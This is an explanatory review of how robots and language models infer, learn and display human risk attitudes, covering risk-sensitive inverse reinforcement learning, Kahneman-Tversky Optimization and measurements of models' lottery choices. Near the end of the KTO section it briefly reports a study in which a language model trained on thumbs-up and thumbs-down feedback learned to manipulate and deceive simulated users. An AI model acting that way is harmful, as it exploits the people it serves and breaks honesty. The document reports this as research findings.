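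Another experiment by Kwon and colleagues is a better test because it fitted and tested the models on separate data. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with a 5% chance that the rewards would differ from the usual ones, and they knew the exact odds. The researchers fitted both models to each player's moves in one game, and the risk-aware model better predicted that player's moves in the other. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. Fifteen preferred an almost certain 0.9 points to a payoff of 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10. Both choices have a lower average payoff than the alternative and fit the lottery-and-insurance pattern.

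A survey of 30 people about driving suggests when a robot needs the more complicated, risk-aware model. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they ran a red light, they would be fined $500. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a smaller fine. Most said they would stop, even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was better on average. The risk-aware model predicted those answers better than the simpler model did. When the chance was 95%, stopping was also better on average, and the two models were equally accurate. In questions where one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time.

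### What the better prediction was worth

Ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with the real robot. Each did five practice trials with each model, then one measured trial with each. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of the trials. With the noisy rational model, the robot planned for the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the participant wanted. With the risk-aware model, the participant and robot finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance, because it replanned fewer movements.

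Participants also felt that they worked more efficiently with the risk-aware robot, but their preference for it narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment was small, and it did not include a robot that always expected participants to choose the stable tower. Such a robot might have worked just as well.

The robot predicted the person's caution and planned around it, without becoming cautious itself. A robot that learns its own task from people may also learn their caution.

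### How a demonstration passes on caution

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues had ten people follow an erratic car in a driving simulator, staying as close behind it as they could without a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of carrying on as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. One participant stayed about three car lengths behind, while another stayed about six behind and often slowed down before the leading car did.

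An agent trained to imitate the second driver would learn to steer and to keep six car lengths away. If it reacted faster than a person, it might not need so much space, but it would keep the gap anyway, because the recordings do not separate skill from caution. Preference feedback and written text can also pass on people's risk attitudes.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, and the agent then learns its own way to earn that reward. Most methods assume that the person maximises the average reward, perhaps with some noise. If the person is cautious, that caution can end up in the inferred reward.

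Suppose a driver loses 1 unit of reward by slowing down early and 2 units by being close when the leading car brakes. With a 30% chance of braking, staying close loses 0.6 units on average, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. The cautious driver acts as if the chance were 85%, which raises the expected loss to 1.7 units, and slows down. An algorithm that assumes risk neutrality can explain slowing down only if the loss from being close when the leading car brakes is more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 units.

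The inflated cost reproduces the driver's behaviour as long as the odds stay the same. But suppose the leading car is already braking, and the choice is between braking hard, at a cost of 2, and swerving into the next lane, at a cost of 3. The driver brakes, since there is no uncertainty to be cautious about. Under the algorithm's reward, braking hard costs more than 3.3, so its agent swerves.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. A person's attitude to risk does not affect which plan is best in an environment without chance, but a risk attitude that has become part of the reward still affects the agent there.

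Singh and colleagues' fits show the effect in one of two cautious drivers. They fitted each driver twice, once with a model of risk attitude and once assuming risk neutrality. The table compares the fitted weights on four penalties.

| Penalty for | First driver, risk attitude modelled | First driver, neutrality assumed | Second driver, risk attitude modelled | Second driver, neutrality assumed |
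|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting closer than 2.5 metres | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling further behind than that | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Driving at a different speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Changing acceleration abruptly | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the second driver, assuming risk neutrality more than doubled the estimated penalty for getting too close and cut the penalty for falling behind by almost two thirds. For the first driver, who kept six car lengths away, the weights changed little, but the risk-neutral model predicted the driving less well.

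### Inferring the attitude as well as the goal

Singh and colleagues model a person as someone who considers a whole set of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. If *Z* is an uncertain cost and 𝒫 is the set, the person evaluates the cost as

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

This is a coherent risk measure. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk neutral. If it contains every possible assignment of probabilities, the person considers only the worst outcome. In the set for the driver who kept six car lengths away, the probability that the leading car would brake ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3.

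In the simplest version, where the costs are known and the person makes one decision at a time, the algorithm starts with every possible assignment of probabilities. If an observed action was the person's best choice, it limits the expected cost under any assignment in the person's set, so the algorithm discards assignments whose expected cost exceeds that limit. In a simulation, the remaining set was close to the true one after about 20 observations.

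Driving is harder because the driver plans several moves ahead and an observer sees only what happened, not what the driver would have done otherwise. Singh and colleagues therefore estimated the cost weights and the shape of the set together, choosing the values that made one minute of driving in the game most probable, and then predicted another minute. Their model's errors in predicting the distance between the cars were 22% smaller than the neutral model's for the driver who kept six car lengths away, and about 3% smaller for the driver who looked risk neutral. Their model did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, which they attribute to overfitting.

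A coherent risk measure can represent distorted probabilities and general caution. But it has no fixed reference point, so it cannot represent someone who is cautious about an even chance of winning 100 dollars and bold about an even chance of losing 100.

Ratliff and Mazumdar's method shares that limit, because it assumes that the person learns by Shen and colleagues' kind of Q-learning. That Q-learning passes prediction errors through a prospect theory curve, so it can capture a stronger reaction to bad surprises than to good ones. The method takes the rewards as given and adjusts the curve's parameters until the agent's choices match the observed ones. It therefore recovers the curve and a policy, but not the person's goal.

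They tested it only on simulated agents. In one test, which used prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., a simulated passenger decided whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. The algorithm's estimated policy was close to the true one. The parameters describe reactions to prediction errors, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1992 estimates, which describe choices between whole gambles.

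### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Another of Ratliff and Mazumdar's tests shows that a good fit may not reveal an agent's true risk preferences. They generated 10,000 routes across a grid from an agent with a loss-averse prospect theory curve, then fitted several kinds of curve to the routes. One was an exponential curve, which bends the same way throughout, unlike the agent's own. The policy fitted with it was further from the true policy on average, but had the same most likely route.

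The driver's early braking is ambiguous in the same way. A penalty of 2 with a perceived chance of 85% explains it, and so does a penalty of 3.5 with the true chance of 30%. In the cup-stacking study, a risk-neutral person who dislikes a collapse at least as much as losing 1.25 points has no reason to build the unstable tower. The robot's model included no motive other than points, so it attributed the choice to risk.

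Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is much worse if one assumes nothing about how people choose. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Three of the possible explanations for a driver's behaviour are:

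- The driver is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do in every situation.
- The driver wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The driver hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Observing the driver in more situations does not help, since all three explanations fit any behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because these three are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any plausible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against that desire. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail.

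Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Assuming that a person maximises a CPT value rules out only the third explanation. The first survives because full rationality is a special case of CPT, and the second because someone who wants nothing maximises a CPT value whatever they do. The algorithm also has to limit what the person can want, for example to avoiding a few penalties, as in the driving game, and even then an ambiguity like the driver's can remain. Neither assumption determines whether the person's loss aversion is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about risky choices, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other one.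 Whether an agent should act on the risk attitude it infers is a separate question.

### Asking again with different odds

An observer can learn little about a person's attitude to risk from one choice, even if the rewards are known. Lazzati and Metelli model this attitude as a utility curve over the total return. They show that many curves can fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows the person's whole policy. Those curves can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

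For example, suppose the utility of a score is the score raised to a power. Someone with a power of 0.9 would switch from the stable tower to the unstable one when its chance of standing reached about 22%, while someone with a power of 0.5 would switch at about 44%. Both would build the stable tower if the chance were 20%, so that choice alone would not distinguish them. Varying the chance and recording where someone switches would give the power.

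Fitting prospect theory requires more varied questions because it has a weighting curve as well as a value curve. If each gamble offers a single prize or nothing, raising both curves to the same power leaves every choice unchanged. Gambles with two different prizes can separate the curves. Lazzati and Metelli also recommend observing a person in several environments, which they note reduces the ambiguity but does not always remove it.

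*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes an algorithm that chooses the environments itself. It sets the probabilities, observes what the person does and uses the answer to design the next question. It starts with a finite list of candidate cost functions and risk attitudes. Under some technical conditions, any two candidates would lead to different behavior in at least one environment, so enough random questions will identify the right one. In simulations, carefully chosen questions identified it faster. The proof assumes that the right candidate is on the list. One intended use is automated financial advice, where a client can answer many hypothetical questions at no risk.

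Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot's own actions are often the main source of uncertainty for the people around it, so it can choose actions that reveal more about their attitudes to risk. In their experiments, choosing actions this way made Singh and colleagues' method converge faster. A car that did the same might have to brake or change lanes just to see how other drivers react, so its designer would need to restrict such actions.

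### When the model of the person is wrong

Some errors in the model matter little. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person chooses more or less consistently than the algorithm assumes, the inferred reward is only rescaled, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error in the assumed consistency as for a 10% error.

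A risk attitude can change which option a person prefers, and more data does not correct for that. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the noisy rational assumption leads to the right policy in the long run only if people choose the best action most often. If participants in the cup-stacking study cared only about points, most of them did not choose the best action. The paper's method instead trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even when that behaviour is flawed. This training needs examples with known rewards, and choosing them introduces the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot supply.

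People may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone whose behaviour is changing, without assuming that the person is close to optimal or always picks what has worked best so far. This could matter for Kwon and colleagues' laboratory participants, who had ten practice trials to learn how often the towers fell. Someone who tried the unstable tower three times had a 51% chance of seeing it fall every time. Someone who saw this might then build the stable tower because of bad luck rather than a dislike of risk, much as epsilon-greedy avoids a lever after a poor start. A robot that treated that choice as a lasting preference would predict less accurately once the person had seen a few unstable towers stand.

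## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: a language model training loss modelled on prospect theory

Kwon and colleagues' robot used a prospect theory model of a person to predict what that person would do. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a similar model of a person to train a language model on human judgements. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the standard training methods' need for a person to compare two outputs for the same prompt. KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output, which is cheaper to collect and more abundant.

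### The loss, step by step

Training starts with two copies of a language model. The reference model stays fixed and the trained model changes. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, the implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to that output:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reward is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point *z*₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average of *r* over the outputs that the trained model itself would produce. The value of a training example is

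$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if the output is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable outputs, respectively. The loss on an example is its weight minus its value, and training lowers the average loss. By default, both weights are 1 and β is 0.1.

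Suppose *z*₀ is 2, a good output has an *r* of 12, and a bad one has an *r* of 7, so training has wrongly made the bad one more likely too.

| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Input to σ | 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1 | 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5 |
| Value | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| Loss | 0.269 | 0.622 |
| Effect of the next update on the output's probability | Up, with strength 0.0197 | Down, with strength 0.0235 |

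An *r* of 12 makes the output about 160,000 times as likely, but for an output of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), this takes only a 6% rise in the probability of each token.

The strength of an update is λβσ(1 − σ), which is largest near the reference point and shrinks with distance from it. A good output with an *r* of −60 would get an update about a hundredth as strong as the good output above. The reference point also discourages the model from raising the probability of its typical outputs along with the good one, because *z*₀ would then rise, and at a *z*₀ of 12 the good output's value would be only 0.5.

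Sampling outputs during training to compute *z*₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the output for another prompt, averaging the log ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that earlier methods already contained a model of human value. Their main example is direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that learns from pairs. Its loss for a preferred output *w* and a rejected output *l* is

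$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta r_w-\beta r_l\big)$$

In DPO, the rejected output acts as the reference point and log σ acts as the value function. Moving one unit above the reference point raises log σ by 0.38, and moving one unit below lowers it by 0.62, so a one-unit loss counts 1.6 times as much as an equal gain. Unlike the prospect theory curve, log σ is concave for both gains and losses, so DPO is never risk seeking among losses.

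They call a loss "human-aware" if it applies a value function to the implied reward minus a reference point. They prove that DPO and the clipped loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO) both qualify. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much an update can gain by changing an output's probability.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares two human-aware methods, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that are not human-aware. The methods were used to train Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion, and GPT-4 judged the results. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

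Four methods are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. The definition is also very loose. The value function only has to be non-decreasing, so a straight line qualifies, although it has neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used a straight line as KTO's value function, one benchmark score fell sharply.

### The 2024 experiments

For the main comparison between KTO and DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. On the Llama models, KTO beat DPO when neither followed earlier fine-tuning, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models there was no significant difference.

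They also trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback dataset and then changed parts of the loss. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
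| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad outputs weighted twice as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good outputs weighted twice as heavily | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO's advantage depended on the test. KTO scored within one point of DPO on general knowledge and programming, but on a multilingual question-answering test it scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5.

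In a separate test with Mistral 7B, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's answers in 62.1%.

Real feedback seldom contains equal numbers of good and bad labels. To imitate this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which left one good example for every ten bad ones. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and the model still outperformed one that DPO had trained on all the data. From such tests they derived a rule for *n*_D good and *n*_U bad examples:

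$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32$$

Good examples should therefore have at least as much total influence as bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they expect that weighting bad examples more heavily may work better.

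### How much prospect theory is in it

| Part of cumulative prospect theory | In KTO |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Present, but it moves as the model changes |
| Value curve that flattens on both sides | Present, as a logistic curve |
| Loss aversion | Optional, and off by default |
| Probability weighting | Absent |
| Monetary outcomes | Replaced by log ratios of probabilities |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the classic power curve with a logistic one because the power curve's exponent makes training numerically unstable. Ratliff and Mazumdar had a similar problem with Q-learning but kept the power curve and shifted it slightly. The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so with equal weights, gains and losses of the same size count equally. At the default β, it is also nearly straight for log ratios within about 10 of the reference point.

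Later descriptions often get the weights wrong. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that KTO penalises bad outputs more strongly than it rewards good ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, then gives both default weights as 1.0.

Even when the weights differ, they only approximate λ in prospect theory, because they depend on an output's label, while λ depends on whether an outcome is above or below the reference point. A good output that the model has made less likely is a loss relative to the reference point, but KTO still gives it the weight for good outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a finer weighting scheme to future work.

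Ethayarajh and colleagues omitted probability weighting because people never see the full range of outputs a model might produce. Their choice of outcome, the logarithm of a probability ratio, is harder to defend. The 1992 estimates came from people valuing dollars, but nobody who reads a chatbot's answer experiences a log probability ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

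### Explanations without psychology

KTO's good results do not depend on this model of human value being right, since there are also statistical explanations for them. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat the task as classification, using the implied reward to predict whether an output is good or bad. They prove that the classifier's ordinary training loss is always above the DPO loss for the same outputs. Lowering the classification loss therefore also limits the DPO loss, which explains why labels on single outputs can replace preference pairs.

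The classifier works better after subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad outputs from every reward. This shift works much like KTO's reference point, but Jung and colleagues derive it by tightening the mathematical bound. In their tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO, while the shifted classifier came close to DPO or beat it.

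According to Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, KTO estimates the total variation distance between good and bad outputs. This distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of outputs. If some set contains 70% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones, and no other set has a wider gap, the distance is 0.5. With equal weights and equal numbers of labels, the average KTO loss is

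$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\sigma]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\sigma]\big)\Big)$$

where σ stands for σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)). The loss is lowest when σ is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere, so the S-shaped curve serves as a soft yes-or-no decision. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend the idea to ranked lists of outputs. Their total-variation loss, which uses the same logistic curve, consistently beat earlier methods for ranked data on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

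The S-shape also protects against wrong labels. Since σ(*u*) + σ(−*u*) = 1, reversing a fraction ε of the labels at random changes the expected loss from σ(−*u*) to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(u)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u)+\varepsilon$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the errors shrink the loss and add a constant but do not change which outputs the model should favour. The DPO loss lacks this property. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested losses that have it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found consistent improvements over DPO and two of its noise-resistant variants.

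Ethayarajh and colleagues also attribute part of KTO's success to how it handles noise and disagreement in preference data. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. The best DPO model raises the odds of A against B by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 and no further, so if the reference model was 100 times as likely to produce B as A, the DPO model still produces B more often. KTO, with desirable and undesirable answers weighted equally, keeps raising the odds of A.

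*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) adapted KTO to image generators and compared three value functions, one that flattens towards gains, one that steepens towards gains, and one that is S-shaped. The S-shaped function worked best, as it had for text. Prospect theory and the statistical accounts both favour an S-shape, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. Loss aversion is a better test, because only prospect theory gives a reason to weight bad outputs more heavily whatever the task. In the Zephyr experiment, doubling the relative weight of bad outputs, a ratio close to the average human estimate of 1.955, cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. This favours the statistical accounts, though it comes from only one model and one dataset.

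### Probability weighting, a year later

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, returns to probability weighting. It tries to explain why online training, which uses fresh outputs from the current model, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. It argues that a model should learn from outputs in the proportions in which people perceive them, and that fresh outputs come closer to those proportions than old ones do.

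To imitate the perceived proportions with old data, they modify rejection sampling, a standard way to make samples from one distribution resemble samples from another. If the ratio of the current model's probability for a token to the reference model's is a fraction *f* of its largest possible value, the ordinary method keeps the token with probability *f*. Their version keeps it with probability *f*^γ, where γ is the parameter of the weighting curve. With the 1992 estimate of 0.61, a token whose ratio is a tenth of the maximum is kept about 25% of the time instead of 10%, so unlikely tokens get extra weight.

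They prove that clipping in PPO is a special case of a two-sided version of this rule, in the limit where the random threshold becomes fixed. They therefore call PPO and GRPO, a related method that scores each output against others for the same prompt, "perceptual losses".

The recipe they recommend is simpler than the theory. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with the trained model from the step before. It also limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues applied it to DPO, KTO and GRPO:

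- For following instructions, online training of Llama-3 8B gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. Offline training with the new recipe closed the gap, and for GRPO it ran more than six times as fast as online training.
- For mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the same 59.3% accuracy when it sampled new answers 64 times less often.

These results are useful but are weak evidence for probability weighting. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which is unrelated to distorted probabilities. The clipping also seems to conflict with the theory, because a token with an extreme ratio stops affecting training, whereas cumulative prospect theory gives extreme outcomes extra weight. When the data were already fresh, the recipe helped only slightly.

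Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary gambles, because they consider it intractable to measure perceptions over so many possible outputs. They list this assumption as a limitation. The recipe also needs reasonable data, and did significantly worse on the quarter of the outputs to which the reference model gave the lowest probability.

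### What people use KTO for

Recent projects mostly choose KTO because their data come as single labels. *Step-KTO* (2025) labels each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect, and *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) labels a model's behaviour in a strategic language game. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses automatic scores for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and discards any answer on which the three disagree.

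Plain KTO has had varied effects on reasoning models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, tested it on factual questions with two Qwen3 models and a small DeepSeek model. On one set of open questions, it raised accuracy from 34.1% to 35.5% for the larger Qwen3 model and from 2.85% to 8.45% for the DeepSeek model, but lowered it from 29.9% to 29.2% for the smaller Qwen3 model. Their own version, which gives more weight to steps typical of successful or failed reasoning, did better than plain KTO on all three, with 37.3%, 12.8% and 31.0% respectively.

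Some projects weight bad examples less than good ones. *LaneRoPE* (2026), which trains models to reason in parallel, uses weights of 1 for good examples and 0.7 for bad ones. *ToolRec* (2026) trains an assistant that suggests queries to phone users, and treats unclicked suggestions as bad examples. It gives these a lower confidence weight than good examples because a missing click is an unreliable sign of dislike.

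### Does a prospect theory loss produce a prospect theory agent?

KTO applies its value function to training examples, so it does not determine how the trained model values a gamble. Suppose the prompt offers a 50:50 bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100, and raters mark "accept" as good and "decline" as bad. KTO makes "accept" more likely whatever the weights are. Raising λ_U, the weight on bad examples, to the human loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 pushes the model further away from "decline", so a more loss-averse loss function makes the model more likely to take the bet. If the raters prefer "decline", the model learns to decline, as it would with a loss function that had no basis in psychology.

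The weights do matter when raters disagree. If a share *p* of the labels on an output are good, KTO makes the output more likely only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_U+\lambda_D}$$

With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. With λ_U at 2.25 and λ_D at 1, it is 69%, so the model would learn to avoid a joke that 60% of people like. This is a form of caution about disapproval, and it would not necessarily carry over to money or safety.

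What the model learns therefore depends mainly on the feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, and the model learned to manipulate those users. The paper attributes this to the imperfect feedback and predicts that other training methods would have the same effect. Likewise, if a model trained with KTO is loss averse, the raters and the text it learned from are more likely causes than KTO's value function.

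## Risk attitudes of language models trained on human text and feedback

Researchers can measure a language model's attitude to risk by giving it the same kinds of gambles that psychologists give to people. The results rarely match prospect theory estimates for people and can change with the wording of the question. It is unclear how much of the attitude comes from human raters, but the few comparisons between stages of training suggest that learning from example answers affects it more than the ratings that follow.

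### How a human risk attitude could reach a model

Training a language model to predict a huge body of text produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and then train it on preference feedback using DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

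The training text includes many accounts of people who bought insurance, sold shares too early or bet again to win their money back, as well as textbooks that describe Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. A model could therefore give loss-averse answers because it learned from loss-averse writers or because it learned the textbook result.

Raters could add their own tastes. Someone who dislikes risk may give better marks to an answer that recommends a savings account over shares. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict such judgements and gives each answer a score *r*. As *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains, training then raises the score while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model and *k* is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives answer *y* with probability

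$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/k}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a cautious and a bold answer equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the cautious one. A standard reward model would score the cautious answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If *k* is 1, the trained model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time, matching the raters, but if *k* is 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time. A slight preference among raters can become almost uniform caution, and the reward model may extend that preference to topics the raters never saw.

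Developers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for a range of risk attitudes, using the average score of its worst answers, where α is the share of answers counted. At α = 1 the average covers all answers, and at α = 0.1 it covers only the worst tenth. The model receives α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. This caution applies to the quality of the model's own answers, so it does not necessarily change how the model values a gamble.

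### Six models at different stages of training

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) examined how post-training changes a model's risk attitude. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, their instruction-tuned versions (post-trained to follow requests), a Qwen2.5 model for mathematics, and a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

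The models first answered a 13-question scale that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, both under neutral prompts and under prompts that told them to play a cautious or an aggressive investor. One question offers a choice between 1,000 dollars for certain (1 point), a 50% chance of 5,000 dollars (2 points), a 25% chance of 10,000 dollars (3 points) and a 5% chance of 100,000 dollars (4 points). A total score of 23 to 28 counts as average.

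Wang, Li and Chen then generated 10,000 pairs of lotteries with equal expected values and 10,000 pairs with different ones. They fitted a range of utility curves to each model's choices, assuming that the model picks the riskier lottery *R* over the safer one *S* with probability

$$P(R)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(U(R)-U(S))\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *U* is the average utility of a lottery's prizes and β measures how consistently the model follows its preference. The fitting was Bayesian, so it started from a plausible range for each parameter and gave more weight to values that made the observed choices likely. The last column of the table gives the share of new choices that the best curve predicted correctly.

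| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 69.6% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 93.9% |
| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 74.9% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 82.7% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 73.7% |

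All six models scored as average investors under neutral prompts. Wang, Li and Chen call this risk neutral, but the average investor is not risk neutral. On the question above, a risk-neutral agent would take the 5% chance of $100,000, which has the highest expected value, and score 4.

Instruction tuning made the models much easier to steer. The gap between scores under the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Tuning also made the models' choices more predictable and their neutral scores slightly more cautious.

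Llama's lottery choices show the same shift towards caution. Epstein–Zin utility, a formula that economists designed for choices over time, fit both the base and the instruction-tuned model best. For a single lottery, it ranks options in the same way as a simple power curve with one risk-aversion parameter. The estimated parameter was 0.91 for the base model, with a wide interval from about 0 to 1.94, and 3.53 for the instruction-tuned model. At those values, an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars is equivalent to a sure 142 dollars for the base model and a sure 123 dollars for the instruction-tuned model.

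Instruction tuning usually combines example answers with preference feedback, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The abstract also refers to "RLHF-aligned" models, but these appear to be the mathematics and distilled models, which are distinguished by their training for reasoning. They differ from the base models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of human ratings.

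A poor fit does not necessarily mean that a model has a complicated risk attitude, because a model that often answers at random or favours whichever option comes first would also be hard to predict. The study limited every answer to 50 tokens, which left a reasoning model almost no room to reason.

The lotteries also cannot measure loss aversion (λ), because every prize is a gain and, with the reference point at zero, λ never enters the calculation. The fitting started from the assumption that λ is around 2, and the data could not change it, so any estimate near 2 from these lotteries would only reflect that assumption.

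### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

Wang, Li and Chen next tried to give the models particular risk attitudes. They chose six target utility curves and used each to label lotteries with the choice that an agent with that curve would make. One target was an extreme risk seeker, who values an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars as much as a sure 179 dollars. Another was the prospect theory value function without probability weighting, with λ at 2.25 and a reference point of 500 dollars, so a prize of 200 dollars counts as a loss of 300.

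Putting up to 40 of these labelled choices in the prompt did not help. Describing a type of investor in the prompt shifts behaviour in the right direction but cannot set a precise level of risk aversion. Fine-tuning worked far better, and DPO beat SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. For the prospect theory target, the instruction-tuned Llama matched 85.2% of new choices after SFT and 92.6% after DPO. The true target curve would match only 94.7%, because the target choices include some randomness.

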